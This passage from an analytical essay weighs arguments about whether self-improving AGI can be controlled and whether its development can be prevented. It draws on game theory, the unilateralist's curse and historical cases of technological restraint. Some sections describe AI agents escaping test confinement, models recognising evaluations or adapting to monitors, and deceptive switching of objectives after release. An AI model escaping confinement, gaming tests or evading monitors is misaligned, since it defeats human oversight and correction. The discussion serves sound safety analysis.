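*The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the systems theorist Forrest Landry's argument from physics and evolution that a self-improving AGI can't be kept to human purposes. To stay true to its purposes, an AGI would have to run a control loop that senses what its actions have caused, compares this with its goals, and corrects the difference. But a self-sufficient AGI would be a vast population of chips, programs, factories and power plants, all of which affect their surroundings in ways that no sensor records. Adding sensors and monitoring software wouldn't solve this, because they have side effects of their own.

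Some of these untracked effects will happen to help the components that cause them last longer or multiply. Those components will become more common, although neither people nor the AGI planned it. Machines can also run in conditions that people can't survive. Making chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and hardware works well with little oxygen or water. Over enough time, the argument goes, selection will make the Earth uninhabitable for people, however benevolent the AGI's original design. Landry's followers call this substrate-needs convergence. *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

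The weakest premise in Landry's argument is that control requires tracking every effect. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the air molecules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires enough capacity to handle whatever disturbances get in the way, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. By this definition, an AGI with the goal of keeping the air breathable would have to measure the oxygen level and be able to restore it, but could ignore nearly everything else. Landry's supporters would need to show that some lethal effect must escape even this kind of monitoring, not just that most effects go unmeasured.

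Selection also needs variation, which an AGI could limit by copying itself very exactly and deciding which new designs to build. One objection to *What if alignment is not enough* is that creating and maintaining such protections takes intelligence, so a superintelligence should find it easier than people do. Landry's side can answer that an AGI that keeps learning and redesigning its hardware produces new variation on purpose. That is a fair point, but the AGI could still reject the variants it designs.

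In the comments on the LessWrong post, a critic argued that an intelligent species can resist a lasting material incentive, since Hindus in India could eat cows but have refrained for many generations. The post's author replied that comparisons with human societies leave out what is special about self-sufficient machinery, which would not depend on people as children depend on their parents. The critic thought the argument showed at most that control is unsolvable in practice. The author answered that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is correct, but showing that control is unsolvable in practice requires evidence about how fast such selection works and how well an AGI could resist it, and Landry's supporters have offered very little.

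### What self-improvement adds

When an AI system redesigns itself, earlier safety tests may no longer apply to it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), proves that even if an AGI has passed a perfect safety check, no algorithm can determine in general whether it will still be safe after it rewrites itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result on the halting problem to every non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs do. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AGI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end.

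This result has the same gap as the one about harm. Gumbau Mezquita grants that people can verify a fixed system at a single moment. They could then reject any change the system proposes without an attached proof. He argues that such schemes sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. He no longer counts such a system as general, but a machine that never rewrites itself could still be an AGI in the ordinary sense.

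Nobody has proofs of this kind for today's large models, so in practice the question is how likely an AI's purposes are to survive. Suppose each generation of AI builds the next and has a 99% chance of passing on its purposes intact. The chance that they survive 50 generations is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For a 99% chance of surviving all 50, the chance of failure at each generation could be no more than about 1 in 5,000.

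The multiplication assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that the steps are independent, and probably neither is exactly true. If the only danger is a 1% chance of a flaw in a method that all the generations share, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of keeping the purposes intact stays at 99%. If more capable generations are harder to check, the odds get much worse. With a failure rate that starts at 1% and doubles every ten generations, the chance of reaching the fiftieth with the purposes intact is about 4%.

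The calculation also treats every failure as permanent. If people or other AI systems catch and repair nine out of ten failures before the faulty generation builds anything, the failure rate drops to 0.1%, and the chance of 50 good handovers rises to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Later repair helps too. If each generation has a 1% chance of drifting and people correct half of the drifted ones at the next step, about 98% of generations have the right purposes in the long run. That is less comforting if a single bad generation can do irreversible damage or stop people from repairing it.

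Beren Millidge, who writes about alignment, treats this as a problem of feedback control. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, quotes his view that a good starting point helps, but that developers will have to keep adjusting the system as it improves. Gyges also quotes an essay's claim that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, perhaps indefinitely. Gumbau Mezquita's argument about an endless chain of supervisors doesn't refute this, because a supervisor that can't certify a system perfectly can still catch nine failures out of ten. A more serious problem is that the supervisor may share the flaw. If the twelfth generation has drifted and also checks the thirteenth, the check is worth little, and the 95% falls back towards 61%.

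Self-improvement could leave people less time to correct an AGI. Bengio points out that a single AI that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and he thinks this might take AI from AGI to superintelligence in months. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the rate of growth rises as the system improves. As an illustration, if the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, the tenth would take about 17 hours, and any number of generations would fit within two years. Human reviewers who needed a month for each generation would fall behind by the fifth.

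Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to end such growth long before it becomes infinite, but they don't know when the frictions would set in. Gyges thinks the need for electricity and computing power will hold it back, since current AI systems use enormous amounts of both, but admits that more efficient algorithms or computers could weaken this argument.

### Evidence from present systems

People are still involved in building each new generation of AI. Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research by AI has only just begun, and human researchers were still in charge during the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic. Nobody has yet observed a long chain of AI systems building one another without human help, so no experiment has measured the failure rate, which the example assumes is 1%.

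Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems are already producing better training data for their successors. If so, a bad habit in one model could already reach the next, which is one way drift could occur. Millidge, quoted by Gyges, sees an opportunity in the same practice, because developers who generate their own data can use it to shape a model's behaviour more deeply and can look for deception before they release anything.

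If AI systems could do alignment research, correction might keep pace with improvement. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers mitigated alignment failures. But someone has to find a failure first, and METR was unable to get useful evaluations out of models, which suggests that models still lack the judgment to find failures.

Confinement has also failed in practice. In 2026, AI agents under test reached computer systems outside their tests. These agents fell well short of AGI, and their escapes had nothing to do with the halting problem. The incidents show that developers can misjudge what a system will do and how well they have confined it. They don't establish that the agents had purposes of their own, because an agent trying hard to complete its task can also access systems it shouldn't. People could still intervene afterwards, but they might not be able to with a more capable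 system.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes several safety policies in which developers acknowledge such risks. Meta's policy lists abilities that could make a model harder to oversee, such as doing AI research autonomously, recognising when it is being evaluated, and adapting its behaviour to a monitor. Google DeepMind's policy covers models that might undermine human control, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. These policies are much better evidence that the companies worry about such risks than that they know how to prevent them.

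Good test results are harder to interpret if a model can recognise that it is being tested. Melo and colleagues describe the theoretical possibility of a large model that does what its developers want during training and switches to another objective after release. Even without deception, tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows about 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. With an AGI they may not, because the most important situation to test is one in which the system could do something irreversible, and no responsible developer would set that up. Good behaviour by today's models is evidence that current training works at current levels of ability, while people can still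 correct the models. It is much weaker evidence about a system that could recognise its tests or resist correction.

Gyges draws a more hopeful lesson from today's models. In 2026 people can convey to a computer what they mean and prefer, which nobody could do ten years ago. This progress weakens the old fear that a machine would cause disaster by following its orders too literally. But a machine could understand what people want without trying to provide it, as a swindler does.

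### Amodei's confidence and Bengio's doubts

In an essay from about 2024, Bengio writes that people who see no cause for worry cannot name a technical method that has been shown to control even current general-purpose AI, let alone a superintelligence.

Bengio also explains why instructions won't be enough. Developers give an AI a goal and a safety specification, presumably in ordinary language. All goes well if the AI can easily reach the goal without violating any reading of the specification. But if the two conflict, a capable AI will search for a reading that lets it proceed, as corporate lawyers do with the law. Legislators can amend the law after companies find loopholes, but Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to correct a superintelligence's specification. Developers also design only how a system learns, and what it learns is so complex and opaque that they can't rule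 out hidden intentions.

These arguments don't show that alignment is impossible, and Bengio thinks scientists might find a way to achieve it. He wants a massive effort to look for one. Until they succeed, he puts the burden of proof on those who say AGI would be safe, because everyone could die if they are wrong.

Amodei thinks the risk depends on developers' choices and believes AGI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company came to believe otherwise. He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones.

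Amodei and Bengio disagree less about the facts than about what to do in the meantime. Amodei accepts that no choices can reduce the risk to zero. The measures he relies on, such as careful training and ways of looking inside a model, lower the risk but don't provide the assurance Bengio wants. Amodei's belief that they can lower it far enough is a forecast. His firsthand knowledge of the methods is a reason to take it seriously, but he also runs a company that depends on its being right. Bengio warns that when future risks are so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution.

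Amodei's confidence is also limited. He wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. He seems to trust careful developers to keep AI to human purposes while they have time to check each generation. That is a much weaker claim than saying a system that improves itself at its own pace can be trusted.

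## Whether AGI can be prevented when many could build it

The speed limits Amodei wants would give people time to check each generation of AI only if every capable developer followed them. According to Premise 2 of the displacement argument, no authority could make them all do so for long. Some people consider this already settled because they think the history of technology shows that people eventually build whatever they can.

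### Technological determinism and its critics

Nick Bostrom proposed a careful version of this idea, the technological completion conjecture, in 2009. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided scientific and technological development doesn't stop. Another wording on the EA Forum covers only "important basic capabilities", which is more plausible because people are unlikely to build every useless machine.

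The conjecture sets no date. AGI in the year 3000 would satisfy it as well as AGI in 2030, so it conflicts with permanent prevention but allows any finite delay. It also applies only if research continues, so it would imply nothing about AGI if all research stopped, for example after a nuclear war. A ban on AGI alone is harder to classify. Read strictly, the condition would still hold because the rest of science would continue, so the conjecture implies that someone would eventually develop AGI. But anyone who thinks a ban could last would reject the conjecture, and the conjecture alone is no evidence that they are wrong.

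Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even when people put barriers in its way.

Barnett and colleagues cite evidence that inventions rarely depend on one inventor. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day. Whole civilisations converged as well. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and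 professional armies, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, inferring from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it.

These coincidences show that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention. But no law forbade Hall or Héroult to smelt aluminium, so the coincidences don't show what happens when a law stops everyone. The Aztec case is better evidence that a technology can be delayed than that it is inevitable. The Aztecs had no steel, guns or ocean-going ships when the Spaniards arrived with them, although people in Europe and Asia had worked iron for well over 2,000 years.

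Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies have held some technologies back. They argue that the United States could nearly give up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job for a similar price, while nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, spread despite efforts to limit them. They also argue that human cloning, which looks like a real exception, would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that prevention fails when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, though they accept that delay and regulation may be possible even then. This conclusion is more believable than the claim that everything is already written, but it is hard to test because so few technologies have ever offered such an advantage.

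Katja Grace, who has surveyed thousands of AI researchers, thinks economic forces are weaker than determinists suppose. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, from fracking to geoengineering. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Progress can also stall when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

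Penicillin is a poor guide to AGI because hardly anyone in 1928 knew what the mould was worth, whereas investors are already paying enormous sums for a chance at AGI. Grace's more important point is her suspicion that people who worry about AI treat any force above zero as unlimited, so they count a delay that can't last forever as no delay.

She also questions whether AGI is the kind of prize that Barnett and colleagues have in mind. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because eating sand isn't in anyone's interest. If AGI would probably destroy whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop most people from building it. This bears on premise 1, that many parties want AGI. They want it because they expect to control it, and they could change their minds.

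Other critics reject the determinism itself. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago argues that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that determinists ignore the possibility of humanity getting better at acting on purpose. Kulveit admits that humanity isn't very coordinated at present but thinks the trend is in the right direction. That would help only if coordination improved before AGI arrived. Drago's proposal could work sooner, but choosing what to build first reshapes or delays AGI without preventing anyone from building it later.

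### The unilateralist's curse

Good information would prevent AGI only if it persuaded every capable developer, since one that misjudged the danger could build it alone. Bostrom and fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several developers all want to benefit humanity, and each estimates, with some error, whether building AGI would do more good than harm. If AGI would in fact be harmful, most of them may see that and hold back, but the developer with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead, and everyone has to live with the result. The more developers there are, the further from the truth the most optimistic estimate is likely to be. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

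If each of n developers independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5%, this risk is 23% for five developers and 92% for 50. It also reaches 92% if five developers face the choice every year for ten years, because together they make 50 choices. To hold the risk for 50 developers to about 22%, an authority would have to reduce p to 0.5%.

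Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research, hire from the same pool and often live under the same laws. These shared influences can make the risk much smaller than the formula suggests. Suppose that nine times out of ten the evidence of danger is so clear that every developer holds back, and that one time in ten it is so misleading that each has an even chance of going ahead. Each developer's p is still 5% overall, but the chance that at least one of 50 goes ahead is only about 10%.

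Developers also react to one another, which can raise the risk. A company that would otherwise hold back may build AGI because it expects a rival to. If that fear raises p from 5% to 15%, the risk with five developers goes from 23% to 56%. The risk therefore depends more on what developers believe about one another, and less on how many there are, than it first appears.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to one another's judgment. If a developer finds that everyone else has decided against AGI, it should suspect that it has made a mistake. This is good advice for people who share aims, but it won't restrain someone who expects to gain at everyone else's expense.

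Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the curse to superintelligence and fear that the least cautious builder could decide the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With n at 72 and p at 5%, the formula gives more than 97%. But n should include only developers who could succeed, and most of those projects had no realistic prospect of building AGI.

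Rendall and colleagues also see a hopeful counterpart to the curse. If a single state finds and shares a way to align AI, other states will probably adopt it, since none of them wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. Having more researchers in more countries would then improve the odds of finding such a method. But the method would protect people only if nearly every developer used it, because one badly built superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

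### How quickly the number of able builders grows

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model today, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability needs. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. With sixfold yearly improvement it would take 2.6 years, and with sixteenfold, 1.7 years. A hundredfold fall turns a $1 billion training run into a $10 million one, which thousands of companies could pay for. Chips also get cheaper. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, threefold algorithmic improvement reduces the cost 4.5-fold a year, and a hundredfold fall in cost takes about three years.

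These figures apply to a capability that someone has already reached. The first AGI might need a training run so large that only two or three companies could attempt it, and everyone else's wait would start then. A serious ban could also slow the rate of improvement, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, often on large numbers of chips, and the ban would cover much of that work. If it cut progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.7, a hundredfold fall would take more than eight years.

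Latecomers don't have to pay for everything themselves. A group that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a training run it could never have afforded and can spend its own money on improving it. In recent years, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by between a few months and a little over a year, depending on the measure. If companies kept publishing their models and the lag stayed at a year, an authority would have about a year between the first closed AGI and one that anybody with the hardware could run. Companies could stop publishing for commercial reasons, and a government can order those in its territory to stop, but it can do very little about models already in circulation.

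*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes other ways to catch up. A competitor can train its own model on the answers of a better one, or steal the better one. The paper also reports that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, where the fifth means withstanding top-priority operations by well-resourced states. If that is still true, the most capable intelligence services should be counted among those who could soon have AGI, even if their countries couldn't have trained it.

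The case for prevention rests on hardware, which comes from very few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia designs the largest share of them. Frontier training also takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. Most people who have run training at this scale work for a handful of companies. Bach's comparison with the budget of a big film is therefore too simple, because someone with $100 million can hire a film crew anywhere but can't buy advanced chips in bulk if the few suppliers refuse to sell.

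Skilled staff are the hardest part of this to control, because they can change employers or move abroad and take what they know with them. Suppliers also cannot control chips already in use, so control over factories limits growth in computing power more than it limits what people can do with existing machines.

A rough calculation shows how long hardware controls might delay AGI. Suppose governments monitored chips under a treaty, and a secret project could still gather a hundredth of the compute that AGI required. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would close the gap in 4.2 years. If better monitoring held the project to a ten-thousandth, it would take 8.4 years. Each further tenfold reduction in hidden compute would add only about two years, so monitoring would have to become ten times as effective every couple of years to keep up. If algorithms improved 16-fold a year, each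 tenfold reduction would add only ten months.

The compute needed to run AGI can't keep falling forever, and nobody knows how low it could go. The human brain uses about 20 watts, which suggests the limit could be very low, but engineers may not get near it soon.

People who want cooperation accept much of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that big data centres will at some point stop being necessary to go beyond the current frontier. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Neither paper gives a date. If they are right, premise 2 is probably true over several decades, at least for controls that rely on hardware alone. It is much weaker over the next several years, because only a few organisations matter and they have even fewer suppliers.

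### Why states might race

A narrow supply chain helps only if the governments that control it want to hold back. Many officials think their country should get to AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, explain the argument that whoever first controls AGI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. In 2024 a US congressional commission accordingly proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also name Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who have wanted democracies to win such a race. But both men backed a slower pace in 2026.

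Seen this way, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell of the table below, the first number is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets. The numbers show only how each state ranks the outcomes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back does little to prevent this, since each side gains by breaking the promise.

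Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change these payoffs in three steps. First, they lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophes more likely. If AI develops twice as fast, for instance, alignment researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. Haste also raises the risks of nuclear war and misuse, which alignment alone wouldn't remove.

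They next lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not give anyone a decisive advantage. A state might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centres before the state got that far ahead. A very fast intelligence explosion might produce such a lead, but it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI.

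Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that hold back can work together on safety and reduce the chance of war. The resulting game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither side gains by switching alone. A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. If q is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 5q from holding back and 3q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back when q is above one third. The exact fraction isn't meaningful, because the payoffs only rank the outcomes, but the calculation shows why inspections and credible promises could work in a stag hunt, while promises alone would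 fail in a prisoner's dilemma.

The contest becomes a stag hunt only at the third step, which adds the gains from cooperation. After the first two steps, A gets 3 whether it races alone or both sides show restraint, and it still does better by racing if B races. Racing therefore never leaves A worse off. An official who thinks the other side would cheat on joint safety work, or learn more from it, has no reason to accept the third step.

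Grace gets a similar result from a model in which the game the states are playing depends on the probability of disaster. Building AGI costs 1 unit. A state that builds alone and survives takes its rival's 10 units, but if anyone builds, there is some chance d that both states lose everything. If its rival holds back, a state's expected gain from building is −1 − 10d + 10(1 − d), or 9 − 20d, which is positive only if d is below 45%. If the rival builds, a state that holds back loses its 10 units whether or not there is a disaster, so it does better to build as well unless d is above 90%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when d is below 45% and a stag hunt when d is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, no sensible state builds AGI, whatever its rival does.

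Hardly any government believes the risk is as high as 45%. But Grace points out that she made up the payoffs, and human extinction is surely far worse than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, a state whose rival isn't building AGI should build only if d is below about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same, because in this model the rival's AGI brings the same risk whether or not a second state builds one too. A greater fear of extinction can persuade a state not to start a race, but has little effect on one that believes its rival has already started.

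Even that belief may not justify racing. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. She found plausible settings in which a state should put everything into safety, even though its rival is racing and AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, because this makes the rival, the likely winner, much safer. The result depends on the rival using the research, which a government in a hurry might not do.

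States could also discourage racing by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow development for a while, but they are unsure whether it would be worth the risk, because an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the related belief that a country must drop its safety rules to stay ahead. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a selfish strategy. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up its safeguards for a lead soon loses the lead too. If he is right, each state's best choice is to keep good rules whatever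 the other does. The situation is then neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and no treaty is necessary.

If rivals catch up within months, as Abiri's figure implies, winning the race is worth less, which is a reason not to run it. But rivals who can catch up that fast are also hard to stop, as premise 2 claims. Abiri's argument works best for rules that slow a developer only slightly, and he thinks well-designed rules can even speed up innovation. It applies much less to a halt, because a country that stopped would fall further behind every month its rival continued.

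Which game the United States and China are playing depends partly on what China wants. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and none of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. They also note that the United States has loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which would be odd if it were in a desperate race. They worry that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. That fear is reasonable in a stag hunt, where each side races only if it expects the other to. The evidence is limited because a secret Chinese project would leave few public signs. However, a project large enough to win would be hard to hide while frontier training still needs huge data centres.

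Even if the American and Chinese governments both agreed to hold back, their agreement would directly bind only the two of them. That might be nearly enough today, because most developers who could build AGI work under one or the other. As the necessary hardware gets cheaper, the two governments would also have to stop people in other countries from building AGI, or be able to defend themselves against whatever those people built.

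## What earlier attempts to restrain technologies show

Since 1945, governments and scientists have tried several times to hold back a technology that others could also build. Three factors help explain whether each attempt prevented, delayed, displaced or reshaped the technology: how many people could build it, how much they wanted it, and whether outsiders could see them working on it.

### Nuclear weapons

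In early 1946 only the United States could build an atomic bomb, but its scientists expected others to learn how. A board of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the US Department of Energy's history site, OSTI, the authority would have had a worldwide monopoly on most major areas of atomic energy and owned the plants and materials needed for bombs. The board had little faith in policing. A history by Y-12, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, says the board preferred strict control of raw materials. If only the authority may run a uranium mine, inspectors can treat any other uranium mine as a violation without having to determine its purpose.

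The plan depended on Soviet cooperation and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, relied more on openness than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American version to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains that Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while leaving the United States far ahead until the details were settled. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

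So prevention failed within four years, but the bomb then spread much more slowly than people feared. In October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). By then, five had tested a bomb. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), when four nations had nuclear weapons, Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with them. In 2026 nine nations have them, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

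Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, so his numbers may have been high, and the gap between 25 and nine probably overstates what treaties achieved. Still, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea worked towards a bomb and stopped. Some countries had a powerful ally's protection, which made a bomb less useful, and others gave way to American pressure. The work was also hard to hide because it took scarce materials and large plants.

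Restraint has been much weaker among the nine countries that already have the bomb. SIPRI counts 12,187 warheads as of January 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired the following month, and in May the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Bach's complaint that the nuclear powers restrained everyone but themselves is fair. People who want to prevent AGI would need to do better than this, because they think even one builder would be too many.

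### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later, states began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons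 sites in 1991.

Any country with a pharmaceutical industry could try to make biological weapons, and a fermenter that grows vaccine bacteria looks much like one that grows anthrax. States spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators.

This historical case fits the displacement argument best. The United States stopped, while the Soviet Union, which was less careful, carried on in secret and took the lead. But the Soviet programme was older than the treaty, so the treaty did not create it, and the lead brought very little advantage. Nixon could stop at little risk because he had nuclear weapons and thought biological weapons added almost nothing to them. A country that gave up AGI while its rival secretly continued could lose far more.

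### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, although nobody had yet been harmed. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that set precautions according to each experiment's estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as researchers gained experience.

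Researchers apparently kept to the pause. Only a few laboratories could do the work, the researchers knew one another, and many depended on the same funder. They also had good reason to expect to resume soon. The pause delayed some experiments by months, and the rules reshaped the field for years.

Even these mild rules pushed some research abroad. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the rules required the highest level of containment. The new company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which was subject to looser rules, and produced human insulin in bacteria first. Bach thinks a ban on large AI models would similarly push researchers towards other designs. Such a shift can be for the better, as Genentech's method was probably safer than Harvard's.

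### Human cloning and edited embryos

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many countries soon banned the cloning of babies. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by the same basic method two decades later, so a human clone may well be possible, but no one has credibly reported one. Barnett and colleagues are right that a clone gives a country no quick advantage. Cloning also offers parents very little, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Restraint has lasted, even though a private clinic could work unseen, because hardly anyone has wanted to clone a person.

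Editing an embryo's genes is easier. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had done so, altering a gene called CCR5 to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. A third child followed. He had used forged ethics papers, and several foreign scientists had known something about his plans but had not spoken out publicly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

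This is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories could have edited and implanted an embryo, and nearly all held back, but one optimist went ahead. Scientists' anger and his prison sentence seem to have deterred others for some years, although American start-ups have since raised money to study embryo editing. He harmed at most three children, and governments could tighten their laws afterwards.

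### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

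CFCs were valuable, so their successful phase-out needs more explaining than the absence of human clones. A few dozen companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont resisted controls until it saw a market for substitutes. Members of the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join, and poorer members got more time and money to make the change. Anyone with the right instruments could also measure the chemicals in the air.

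These measurements revealed a large violation. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The extra emissions will slightly delay the ozone layer's recovery. A treaty on CFCs can work despite some cheating because the harm grows with the amount released.

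### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin made versions of bird flu that spread between ferrets through the air. They wanted to learn which mutations to look out for, but critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause at first affected 21 projects, but about half later received exemptions. In December 2017 case-by-case review replaced the pause.

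Only a few laboratories did this work, and their publications and grants made most of it visible. The pause applied to some foreign laboratories because they also received American funding, but not to private research or work that other governments funded. It delayed some projects and changed how later ones were approved.

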